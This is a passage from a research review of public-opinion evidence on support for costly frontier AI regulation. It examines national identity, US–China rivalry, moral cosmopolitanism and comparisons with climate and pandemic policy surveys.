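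With only 42 countries, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.63 to −0.11. One strength is that people reported their national identity before the lockdowns, so the lockdowns can't have created that attachment. But movement also falls when a government orders people to stay at home, whether or not they agree with the order. Countries with more national pride may have had stricter lockdowns, so the result is better evidence of compliance than of support.

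Only 28 countries in the survey had purely representative samples, while 36 relied on whoever the researchers could easily recruit. This sampling doesn't seem to have created the link between identity and support, since the effect of identity on keeping distance was twice as large in the representative samples (0.16 against 0.08). A more serious problem is that the survey measured identity and support at the same time, during an emergency, so people may have come to feel more attached to the nation because they had joined in a national effort.

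### Why AI may differ from a pandemic

When Portugal closed its restaurants in April 2020, many other countries were closing theirs too, and no rival stood to gain. The pandemic study therefore shows how people attached to their country act when protecting compatriots is the only national interest at stake, but not how they act when that protection might also make their country fall behind its rivals.

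The effect of national attachment also depends on what national leaders say. Van Bavel and colleagues note that people who identify with a group tend to follow its norms, and that political leaders in the pandemic often told the public that everyone was in it together. A patriotic person who followed such a leader would have supported the restrictions. In the United States in 2026, President Trump opposes slowing AI down, the Los Angeles Times reports, so the same readiness to follow a leader would lower support for regulation.

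Van Bavel and colleagues also cite American research in which threats to national identity reduced support for public health measures. They conclude that appeals to the nation should be made carefully. Losing the lead in AI to China could well feel like such a threat, and opponents of a bill would have reason to describe it that way.

### How much do Americans want to lead?

Most Americans want their country to be ahead in AI, but fewer than half consider it very important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults on how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The table omits "somewhat important" responses.

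| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 22% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 34% | 29% |
| Men | 50% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 25% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 26% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% |

Other surveys are consistent with these figures, though their results look more dramatic. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew's survey, 77 percent called leadership at least somewhat important, close to the 79 percent in Gallup's. So roughly three-quarters of Americans want their country to lead in AI, and perhaps half of those care a great deal about it.

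RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. People who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership than others. RAND concludes that the worry comes from general rivalry with China and has little to do with AI itself. The evidence is indirect, because people can fear Chinese AI in particular without knowing much about the technology. If RAND is right, the worry may depend more on relations between the US and China than on what AI companies do.

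A poll by the Associated Press and NORC in late September 2026 found a similar pattern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to make human control of AI, the protection of workers and technological innovation high priorities. They differed much more on competing with other countries, which Republicans considered more important. Since the two parties value innovation about equally, this difference seems to reflect their views on competition between nations rather than their enthusiasm for technology.

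Competition with China ranked well below human control in this poll. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations, whose members want protection from AI. Neither ranking shows which goal people would give up.

### Does wanting to lead turn people against rules?

The groups of Americans who care most about leading in AI are also the most willing to race. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which voters chose between developing AI carefully and moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. Men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over, the same groups that stand out in Pew's survey, were more likely than women, Democrats and voters under 30 to favour moving quickly. But most people in every group still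 chose careful development.

This pattern doesn't prove that the wish to lead makes people less cautious. Republicans may favour speed because they dislike government rules in general, and men may favour it because they worry less about AI.

Many Republicans also appear to hold both attitudes. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, and in Gallup's, 79 percent would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. If both figures held for the same people, at least 33 percent of Republicans would hold both views (54 + 79 − 100). That would be about six in ten of those who care strongly about leading, so for most of them, wanting to lead doesn't rule out accepting slower development, at least when the question doesn't mention a rival.

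When the question does mention one, some people change their minds, as some Trump voters in the POLITICO poll apparently did. But Swartz reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority of American voters chose stricter rules even if this might mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents. Of these polls, this survey came closest to making people choose between stricter rules and their country's lead, although the word "might" let respondents hope to keep both.

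### Slower, but faster than China

Americans in a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. CBS News suggests this is because they see a need to develop it faster than China and hope it will lead to medical and scientific discoveries.

The United States can slow AI development and still stay ahead of China if its lead is large enough, but only 12 percent of adults in Pew's survey thought the United States was more advanced in AI. Another 36 percent thought China was ahead, 18 percent thought the two were level, and 33 percent weren't sure. Republicans were more confident of a US lead than Democrats, but 30 percent of them still thought China was ahead, compared with 17 percent who thought the United States was.

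Some people think China is ahead in AI and want the United States to develop it faster than China, but also want development to slow down. They can get both only if China slows down even more than the United States. Many Americans who tell pollsters they want slower development may therefore be imagining a slowdown in both countries. Others have probably never compared this wish with their wish to outpace China. Pollsters could find out by asking the same people whether they would still want a slowdown if unilateral regulation slowed the United States but not China.

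Many people outside the United States also believe China is ahead in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, a clear majority believed China had overtaken the United States. This belief could weaken the argument for racing, because people who hold it see no lead left to protect, or strengthen it, if they want to catch up.

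### Rules that hurt the rival

Patriotic voters should find it easiest to support rules that hurt a rival more than they hurt their own country. TIME reported a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63 percent of American voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Support was higher among Republicans (73 percent) than Democrats (59 percent), although Republicans are usually less enthusiastic about AI regulation. The ban would also hurt American companies, which would lose foreign customers.

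In the same poll, 75 percent of voters in each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question presented caution as a way to defend the country, describing the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This wording may explain why the usual gap between the parties disappeared, but the Institute gave everyone the same version, and the poll predates Trump's campaign against slowing down. The result is therefore not evidence that patriotic wording works, though the idea is worth testing in an experiment.

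The effect of national attachment may also depend on which country's companies have to obey the rules. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign AI and support domestic AI. If this also applies to regulation, national attachment would lower support where strict rules mainly burden domestic companies, as in the United States and China, and raise it where they mainly burden foreign ones. A patriotic German might like a costly testing regime for American and Chinese models because it shows that Germany decides what Germans use.

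In the seven-country experiment, only the Chinese and American publics did not prefer international rules, which is consistent with a difference between countries that lead in AI and countries that don't. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that opinion on trade and the environment also reflects a country's position in international competition. But they didn't measure national identity, and people can be strongly attached to their country and still want treaties.

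National feeling may also make people accept sacrifices that go against regulation. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an experiment in which some Chinese internet users were reminded of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and people with a college education. The researchers inferred from these differences that nationalism is the likely reason for the effect, but the differences could have other causes.

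If this interpretation is right, these people willingly gave up protection for the sake of their country. The pandemic study can't show whether patriotic people will accept costly regulation, because a government can also ask for sacrifices to win the AI race.

### Support for military AI

National rivalry should matter most for military uses of AI, where a country that falls behind could lose a war. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed people in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI are, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

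The table shows how much the average rating, on a 1-to-7 scale, rises with each extra point on one of several attitudes when the others are held constant.

| Attitude | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Seeing AI as beneficial to society | 0.45 |
| Hawkishness (accepting military force) | 0.17 |
| Seeing AI as risky to society | 0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.10 |
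| Moral opposition to autonomous weapons | −0.01 (ns) |

Hawkish people were more supportive, as the argument about rivalry predicts. The most and least hawkish respondents would differ by about one point (6 × 0.17), while those who see the most and the least benefit in AI would differ by about 2.7 points. Even for weapons, then, people's general opinion of AI seems to matter more than their views on military strength.

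Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see AI as risky to support military AI less, but they supported it slightly more. One explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it before an enemy does. If so, warnings about powerful AI could lead some people to favour an arms race rather than regulation. Another explanation is that some people regard AI as important, and so expect both great benefits and great harm. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

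Trust in China to behave responsibly had no clear link with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. Distrust of Russia was linked to slightly more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Rivalry may therefore affect opinion mainly where people feel directly threatened. Many Americans may worry about Chinese leadership in AI without feeling threatened enough to change their views on military AI.

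Jungherr and colleagues measured hawkishness by asking whether war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests and whether the country needs a strong military. Someone who loves their country may answer no to both. The researchers also didn't ask about regulation, and a hawk could want both AI in the army and strict rules for civilian models. Fully autonomous lethal force got the least support in every country, so people who accept military AI still want limits on it.

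### An experiment with a patriotic message

Only one experiment seems to have tested a nationalist message about AI on a random group of people. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey of Americans, describes it. One group read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third read a message about the common good of humanity.

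Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist message had little effect on their answers. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI. Everyone had already read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, which may explain why the nationalist message had little further effect. The answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so many people saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it.

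The outcomes in that experiment were military spending and cooperation, so the effect of national attachment on support for costly AI regulation remains untested. A better experiment would first measure national identity and narcissism with the statements from the pandemic study. Researchers should ask those questions at least a week before the rest of the survey so that they don't influence the other answers. All participants would then vote on the same law, such as one requiring independent testing of the most capable models before release, at a cost of 10 dollars a month per household.

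Before the vote, a random half of participants would read that testing protects their compatriots from attacks. A separately chosen random half would read that the law could allow a rival country to take the lead, so a quarter would read both messages and a quarter neither. To test Cheng's idea, researchers could also vary whether the law covers only domestic companies or every company that sells its models in the country.

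People who identify strongly with their country should respond most to the message about attacks if attachment makes them willing to protect compatriots, and most to the message about the lead if it makes them unwilling to help a rival. If the wish for recognition drives the response, the message about the lead should mainly affect national narcissists, even among people with equally strong national identity.

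Such a study would have to be large. If about 60 percent support the law, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect of one message requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 3,000 people per country.

Researchers would need four times as many respondents, or about 12,000 per country, to detect whether the effect is 5 points larger among people who identify strongly with their country than among those who identify weakly. They would need to survey at least the United States, China and one country without a frontier AI developer. The quarter of respondents who read both messages would be the most useful group for predicting a real vote, since voters in a campaign would hear both.

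## Does concern for people everywhere raise support?

Voters who care about foreigners have an extra reason to accept the cost of regulation, because safer frontier AI also benefits people abroad. Suppose an American rule lowered everyone's risk by the same amount. An American who valued all lives equally would count about 24 times as many beneficiaries as one who considered only Americans (8.2 billion ÷ 340 million). In Portugal the ratio would be over 700, although a Portuguese rule would address far less of the risk.

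Nobody has shown that concern for people everywhere raises voters' support for regulating AI. Research on concern for foreigners deals mostly with charity, climate policy, redistribution and the pandemic, and its results may not apply to AI. The closest test on AI is GovAI's 2018 experiment, in which a message about the common good of humanity had no clear effect.

### Statements and split dollars

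Psychologists usually measure moral cosmopolitanism by asking people how much they agree with a set of statements. One statement in *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection* (Bai, Gauri and Fiske, 2021) is that citizens of the respondent's country "should accept a reduction in their standard of living" if this increases global equality.

Economists tend to have people divide money instead. In *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2019) define moral universalism as how constant a person's altruism and trust stay as social distance grows. They asked participants to split a hypothetical 100 dollars between a random person in their own country and a member of one of their own groups, such as a neighbour or someone of the same religion. Each participant made ten of these decisions, plus others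 involving foreigners. Participants also divided 100 "trust points" in parallel tasks.

Universalists in this sense are as generous as other people but spread their generosity more evenly, so universalism could change whom they want to protect without making them willing to pay more. Many of the tasks also involve only compatriots, and someone who treats a stranger across the country like a neighbour may still care little about foreigners. Moral cosmopolitanism is therefore more relevant to who would pay to protect the world.

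### Sharing benefits and preventing harm

Bai and colleagues used pilot studies to cut 81 statements to 21, which they then put to 5,772 people in nationally representative samples from China, Colombia, Germany, Guatemala, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They kept nine statements, and the answers to these fell into two groups. Five statements, including the one about living standards, concern sharing benefits with foreigners, and the other four concern harm, for example that a terrorist attack abroad is as bad as one at home.

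| | Sharing benefits | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (1–6) | 3.39 | 5.27 |
| People above the midpoint of 3.5 | 46% | 95% |
| Lowest country | United States (2.93) | Japan (4.55) |
| Highest country | Spain (4.01) | Spain (5.66) |

Bai and colleagues conclude that people will sacrifice national well-being for foreigners, and more readily to prevent harm than to share benefits. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because three of the five statements about benefits involve accepting a lower standard of living, while none of the four about harm involves giving anything up. One of those four, for example, is about whether a distasteful joke is equally inappropriate when the target is foreign. The 49-point gap may therefore come from the mention of a sacrifice as much as from any difference between harm and benefit. Agreement bias also favours the cosmopolitan side, because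 agreeing with any of the nine statements raises the score.

The scores did predict some behaviour. Participants received a dollar to divide between Teach for All, a charity that works on education worldwide, and its national counterpart, such as Teach for America. Participants who scored one point higher on the benefits scale gave the worldwide charity 4 percentage points more on average, which implies a gap of about 20 percentage points between the top and bottom of the scale. An extra point on the harm scale predicted only 1 percentage point more. When participants could also keep the money, the worldwide charity's share fell by 19 percentage points, about as much as the gap between the top and bottom of the benefits scale.

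The harm scale predicted answers to questions about hurting foreigners better than the benefits scale did. People who scored high on the harm scale were less willing to push an immigrant off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five fellow citizens, while scores on the benefits scale made no difference to their answers. For each additional point on the harm scale, support for cutting their country's carbon emissions was 0.35 points higher, but support for cutting their own was only 0.09 points higher.

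The result on national emissions is the closest comparison to costly regulation of frontier AI, because in both cases a country restrains itself partly for the sake of people elsewhere. However, the example question that Bai and colleagues give mentioned disappearing island nations as the victims but didn't include a price.

### Can a few sentences make people more cosmopolitan?

Bai and colleagues also asked participants to explain their donations, and trained a language model to find the words that best predicted how much went abroad. People who gave more to the worldwide charity tended to write "world", "both" and "education", while those who gave more at home tended to write "our", "own" and "first".

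The researchers then ran an experiment on 1,162 Americans. Some read eight sentences by earlier participants in favour of giving worldwide, and others read eight in favour of helping their own country first. To make people think about the sentences, the researchers had them type pros and cons or tell a personal story about each. Participants then divided a dollar among national and international charities. Those who had read the sentences favouring worldwide giving gave 50 percent to international charities, compared with 38 percent in the other group. The usual share in earlier studies was about 36 percent, so the sentences favouring worldwide giving probably account for most of the gap.

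The sentences were arguments for giving abroad, so it is hard to accept Bai and colleagues' claim that they worked by bringing certain concepts to mind, without overt persuasion. One sentence said the money must go to both organisations in equal parts, and on average participants gave exactly half. Some participants may have just done what the sentence said. Still, the effect was almost as large (10 points) when the researchers left out the education charities that the sentences were about.

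Participants donated straight after the reading, and Bai and colleagues have no data on how long the effect lasts. They didn't try the method on statements about preventing harm, since nearly everyone already agreed with those. A campaign for AI rules would need people to stay convinced until a vote, and to give up their own money instead of the researchers'.

### Is AI safety the easier case?

If people think of AI safety as preventing harm, concern for foreigners should raise support for it more than for foreign aid. An American company whose model helps terrorists attack Colombia is like a factory that poisons a river flowing into the next country. People who scored high on the harm scale were also more willing to boycott companies that exploit weak safety standards abroad. This argument is strongest in the United States and China. A Portuguese testing rule would mainly protect the Portuguese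 from foreign models, so it would make few foreigners safer.

But regulation can also withhold benefits from foreigners. If a licensing rule delays a model that would help doctors in Ghana, someone who cares about people everywhere might oppose the rule for Ghanaians' sake. They would have to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a likely delay in better medicine, and could reasonably support or oppose the rule.

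It is also hard to predict what people will see as preventing harm. In August 2020, Bai and colleagues gave 100 Americans a choice between petitions to supply masks to the world or to America, and let them click for their favourite as often as they liked. Another 100 did the same for vaccines. Views on sharing benefits, but not views on harm, predicted support for sending masks abroad. For vaccines, views on harm mattered more. Masks and vaccines both protect people from the same virus, and the researchers say they didn't expect the difference until a preliminary survey showed it. People could see an AI licensing law as sharing benefits or as preventing harm, perhaps depending on how its supporters describe it.

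Even if people see AI safety as preventing harm, the 95 percent who condemn harm to foreigners haven't agreed to pay to prevent it. The 46 percent figure from the benefits scale is probably a better guide to how much concern for foreigners can add to support for a costly rule. Total support could be much higher, because AI rules also protect compatriots. Americans scored lowest on that scale, which is bad news for supporters of regulation because the US government has the most power over frontier developers.

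### Universalists and government spending

Universalists want more government spending in some areas and less in others. Enke and colleagues asked about 15,000 people in seven countries how many dollars per person their government should collect and spend in each of eight areas. In Australia, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, universalists wanted more for welfare, the environment, affirmative action and foreign aid, and slightly more for health care, but less for the military, the police and border control. In Brazil and South Korea, universalism explained very little of these preferences.

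AI regulation could belong with the policies that universalists support or with those that less universalist people support. Enke and colleagues argue that less universalist people want protection from strangers because they trust strangers less. If so, they might support rules that keep powerful models away from terrorists, as they support policing. Universalists might prefer rules that protect people worldwide, as they support environmental protection.

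The wording could even reverse who supports a policy. When Enke and colleagues asked about spending on peacekeeping and humanitarian missions abroad, universalists became more supportive of the military than other people. Similarly, a campaign that presented AI rules as a service to humanity might win over universalists but lose some voters who would have backed the same rules if they were presented as national defence.

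In a second study, *Morality and Climate Policy Attitudes*, Stötzer and Zimmermann (2026) tested whether universalists also support specific measures against climate change. They surveyed 1,337 Americans in February 2023, using a short version of the money task with three decisions. Respondents counted as universalists if they gave the stranger at least 50 dollars on average, and 49 percent did.

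Respondents rated two national policies and an international one, a global carbon budget under which countries that exceed their share compensate those that stay below it. The table shows how much support rises, on a 5-point scale, when universalism rises by one standard deviation. The second column holds personal characteristics constant, including party, trust and altruism. The third also holds concern about climate change constant.

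| Policy | No controls | Personal characteristics | Climate concern too |
|---|---|---|---|
| International carbon budget | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| National green infrastructure programme | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| National carbon tax with cash transfers | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Universalists were more supportive of all three policies. The gap was widest for the carbon tax, which has the most visible cost. About 60 percent of universalists supported it, compared with about 50 percent of the others. This 10-point gap is modest, and it shrinks a great deal in the third column. That column may be too strict a test, though, because universalism could itself make people worry about the climate.

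Universalists were also more likely to expect their own household to gain from the two national policies, so some of their support did not involve a sacrifice. In separate tasks, respondents divided the cost of a 100-dollar climate donation between an American and a foreigner, and universalists tended to charge the American more. But both payers were hypothetical strangers, and it is easier to decide that other Americans should pay than to pay oneself.

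### Global policies that cost the respondent money

In *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, Fabre (2025) asked 12,001 people in the United States, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and seven European countries about policies, many of which would cost rich countries money. Nearly all of these policies won majorities in every country, though Fabre mostly reports "acceptance", the share in favour among people who were not indifferent. If 40 percent support a policy, 20 percent oppose it and 40 percent are indifferent, acceptance is 67 percent.

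The most popular policy, a 2 percent tax on billionaires' wealth, had 81 percent acceptance, but almost none of the respondents would pay it. Other results are better evidence of willingness to sacrifice. Majorities in every country preferred globally coordinated climate policies to the status quo, even if this meant fully electric cars by 2045 and doubled prices for heating fuel, flights and red meat. When people could design their own redistribution of world income, nearly half chose one that would make them poorer, and fewer than a tenth chose one that would make them richer.

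Fabre considered whether people were exaggerating their support. He draws partly on earlier work with colleagues in the United States and four Western European countries, on a "Global Climate Scheme" that would give everyone in the world an equal right to emit and so cost rich countries money. In one test, a list experiment, they showed some respondents a list of policies that included the scheme and others a list without it, and asked only how many they supported. The difference between the average counts shows how much support the scheme has without any individual disclosing a view. They found no sign that people overstated their support to look good. Six in ten also preferred a political programme that included the scheme to one that didn't, and most were willing to sign a petition for it.

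The new survey tested for "warm glow", the pleasure of supporting a good cause that one doesn't expect to succeed. Fabre told a random half of respondents about steps that countries had already taken towards global solidarity, such as an international levy on shipping. This raised the share who thought large international transfers were likely by 7 points, from 33 percent. If warm glow explained support, support should have fallen, but the share of policies people supported rose by 1 point.

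From these two effects, Fabre estimates that believing in the transfers raises the share of policies a person supports by 18 points. This estimate is less certain than the finding that support didn't fall, because it assumes the information affected support only by making transfers seem likely. Respondents had also just read that other countries were cooperating, which may have encouraged them to do their part.

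None of these tests, including the petition, cost participants any money. In the earlier study, a made-up negative media campaign also reduced support for the climate scheme by 11 points. Fabre points out that a policy favoured by three-quarters of people would still have a majority after such a drop. But a drop that size could easily end the majority for a policy like the AI pause, which at most about half the public supported in the POLITICO poll.

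Most people also give little thought to global redistribution. When Fabre asked open questions about their concerns, people mentioned the cost of living most and almost never named global inequality as a neglected issue. Yet when he asked whose interests they vote for, 45 percent chose humans in general or all sentient beings, and 32 percent chose their fellow citizens. This answer predicted views on global policies better than income, country or party choice did. Support for these policies was among the lowest in the United States and the highest in Spain, Italy and Saudi Arabia, which is consistent with where Spain and the United States ranked in Bai and colleagues' survey.

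### How many people feel like citizens of the world?

Global Nation, an organisation that promotes international cooperation, commissions a yearly Ipsos survey of about 22,000 people in 31 countries. In the 2025 survey, 31 percent said they felt more like citizens of the world than of their own country (Hope 2025, *Global Solidarity in 2025*). The same share agreed that their taxes should go towards solving global problems, and 52 percent would let international bodies enforce solutions to problems such as pollution.

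All three figures had fallen slightly since 2024, though Hope and Damluji (2025), in *Global Solidarity Report 2025*, call the shift "remarkable and troubling". The reported 8 percent drop on taxes is relative, from about 34 to 31 percent, and global identity fell by less than one percentage point.

A year later the trend had reversed. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports that four in ten people felt more like world citizens, slightly more than four in ten supported using their taxes for global problems, and nearly two-thirds supported international enforcement. Agreement with each statement rose by 6 or 7 points. The 2026 report gives the 2025 tax figure as a little over a third, so comparing the new figure with Hope's 31 percent would exaggerate the rise.

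The new averages are weak evidence about rich countries, because Global Nation gives each middle-income country about five times the weight of a high-income one. Middle-income countries therefore make up roughly four-fifths of the total, and most of their samples lean towards urban, well-connected people. In Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, agreement with two of the three statements fell.

India had the largest rise in global identity, up 14 points to 57 percent, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey finds rising support for global solidarity and cooperation*. Part of that rise may not be real. In a separate survey, *What Worries the World?* (2026), Ipsos warns against comparing Indian results over time because it changed its method there. But India counts for only 6 percent of the global score, so its rise added less than a point to the average (0.06 × 14 ≈ 0.8).

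Global Nation attributes the rebound partly to a backlash against American foreign policy. It didn't test this explanation, though the timing fits. If people's sense of world citizenship rises and falls with the news, it's a weak basis for public support of a safety regime that taxpayers would have to fund for decades.

Global identity is also strongest in countries with little power over frontier AI. For *Beyond WEIRD societies*, Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 9,807 students in 45 countries in 2022 and 2023, asking questions such as how close they felt to all humanity or to people all over the world. Students in India, South Africa and Ghana consistently scored highest, and many European countries were near the bottom. Students are not typical of their countries, and 69 percent of these were women. The differences between countries were also fairly small, accounting for 11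 to 18 percent of the variation in scores.

People can feel close to humanity without being willing to make sacrifices for it. In Bai and colleagues' eight countries, both scales had a correlation of only 0.25 with identification with the world. The share of people who call themselves world citizens in a survey is therefore a poor estimate of the share who would give something up for foreigners.

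### Do people have to choose between nation and world?

Many people seem to feel like citizens of both their country and the world. Hamer and colleagues cite World Values Survey data in which most people in almost all of 58 countries saw themselves as world citizens. But in Global Nation's survey, only a minority say they feel *more* like citizens of the world than of their country.

Hamer and colleagues found stronger global identification in societies with traditional values, which tend to have more national pride, though they had expected it to be weaker. This is indirect evidence that people can feel both, since the proud and the globally minded in those countries could be different people. Global Nation claims that most of its self-described world citizens also feel patriotic, but gives no figures.

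Better evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who measured how loyal 504 Americans were to their own groups. Loyalty correlated at −0.16 with sharing benefits with foreigners and at −0.15 with preventing harm to them. More loyal people were slightly less cosmopolitan, but loyalty barely predicts how much someone cares about foreigners.

A rule that prevents an AI catastrophe serves both compatriots and foreigners, so a patriot who also cares about humanity has two reasons to support it. In the pandemic study, people who identified more strongly with their nation were slightly more supportive of restrictions. Loyalty to country and concern for humanity conflict when opponents say that the rule will let a rival take the lead.

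### Would cosmopolitans rather wait for a treaty?

People who care about the whole world may prefer international rules to national ones, as internationalists did in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country AI survey. Global Nation's respondents were much more willing to let international bodies enforce solutions than to see their own taxes go towards global problems. Some cosmopolitans might therefore reject a costly national law and wait for a treaty.

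The climate evidence suggests that most people who are concerned for people everywhere would not oppose a national law just because they prefer a treaty. In Stötzer and Zimmermann's survey, universalism predicted support for the two national policies almost as well as for the international one, and the differences are within the margin of error. Bai and colleagues' harm scale also predicted support for cuts in national emissions. People can prefer a treaty and still support a national law, and a treaty would usually need national laws to put it into effect.

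However, people in these two studies weren't asked to choose between their country regulating alone and waiting for other countries. Someone who cares about people everywhere has good reason to oppose a national rule if it would just drive developers to a country with weaker rules, since the world would be no safer. They might also think their country loses bargaining power if it regulates before others have promised anything.

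Fabre's survey suggests that support doesn't require every country to take part. Acceptance of the climate scheme fell only from 68 to 65 percent when the participating countries' share of world emissions shrank from 72 to 33 percent. But even the smaller group was a coalition, so the result doesn't show what people would accept from one country acting alone. Still, an American law could cover many frontier developers, so cosmopolitans in the United States have less reason to wait for a treaty than those in a country whose rules would address only a small part of the danger.

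## How does support compare with support for climate action, pandemic measures and defence?

A stable climate, protection from pandemics and national defence are collective goods, like a lower risk of catastrophe from AI. Researchers have more experience asking people to pay for these goods than for AI safety, so the answers give some idea of how much support remains when the danger is familiar and the cost is specific. The comparison also matters in practice because the same taxpayers who pay for armies, vaccines and wind farms would pay for government spending on AI safety.

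### How AI ranks among other worries

Just over a third of people in Public First's 15-country poll placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries. The poll covered rich countries such as Japan and the United States and poorer ones such as Nigeria and Vietnam, but not China.

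Nearly two-thirds, however, did not count AI among their top concerns. Many of them may still want AI regulated, since people can support a policy without caring much about it. But priorities matter when a government chooses what to fund, and voters rarely punish it for neglecting something they seldom think about.

Even people who rank AI near the top of the list may not be thinking of catastrophe. Many of Public First's respondents described AI taking control, but job loss was also among the most common fears. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) lists misinformation, job displacement and data privacy as the top concerns, with fewer people worried about threats to the economy or human civilisation.

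People are less likely to name AI as a danger when they have to think of dangers themselves than when they choose from a list. In summer 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The table compares their answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list.

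| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. That difference alone should make the 2024 figures higher, and for climate change, pandemics and asteroids they are. The AI figure is only about half as high. (Nuclear weapons also fell, probably because many people just wrote "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately.)

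People seem to accept AI as a danger when someone suggests it, but don't often think of it on their own. Rethink Priorities also suggests that some people may have felt silly writing it down. Both surveys are old for this subject, and AI may come to mind more easily after the incidents of 2026.

In *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) report that 80 percent of 1,141 Australians surveyed in early 2024 believed preventing catastrophic risks from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. This is compatible with the British result, despite looking completely different, because the Australians were judging a statement that already named the danger, and they could call all three dangers priorities without giving anything up. The 80 percent therefore doesn't show that Australians would divide a budget equally between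 the three.

Eighty-six percent of the same Australians favoured a new regulator, and two-thirds would have supported a six-month pause. Two years later, only 9 percent of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026). Most Australians apparently want the government to deal with AI but don't follow what it does.

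### Planning for catastrophe in New Zealand

*Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, by Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, describes a July 2024 survey of just over 1,000 New Zealand adults that grouped AI with other potential catastrophes. Sixty-six percent wanted the government to develop specific plans for extreme risks, and 60 percent wanted a dedicated commission or agency. Only 8 to 15 percent were opposed, depending on the question, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure.

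Support for plans was higher among people who were older, better educated, richer or more trusting of scientists. Left-right politics made no significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar pattern in agreement that AI requires regulation in their seven-country survey, which suggests that the same kinds of people favour government action on several large, unfamiliar risks.

However, the New Zealand questions didn't include a cost, and they covered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers as well as AI, so they can't show how much of the support was for action on AI. A plan is also easier to support than a regulation, because the country that pays for it keeps most of the benefit. For instance, Kerr and colleagues worry that New Zealand's farms depend on imported fuel. A secure fuel supply would help feed New Zealanders after a nuclear war whatever other countries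 had done, whereas a strict New Zealand rule on frontier AI would do little about a model that escaped human control in California.

### One percent of income for the climate

The largest survey about paying for a global collective good is about climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Weighted by population, 69 percent said yes. Another 6 percent would give a smaller share, and 26 percent would give nothing. The share willing to give 1 percent ranged from 30 to 93 percent across countries and was above half in 114 of them.

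Giving up 1 percent of income is a larger personal sacrifice than any in the AI polls. For a household earning 60,000 dollars a year, it comes to 50 dollars a month. If 69 percent of people would do the same for AI safety, governments would have little reason to fear a backlash from voters.

But the question was vague in ways that make it easy to say yes. It referred to a contribution without mentioning a tax, who would collect the money or what it would achieve. One percent also sounds small, and respondents may not have worked out how much money that would be for them.

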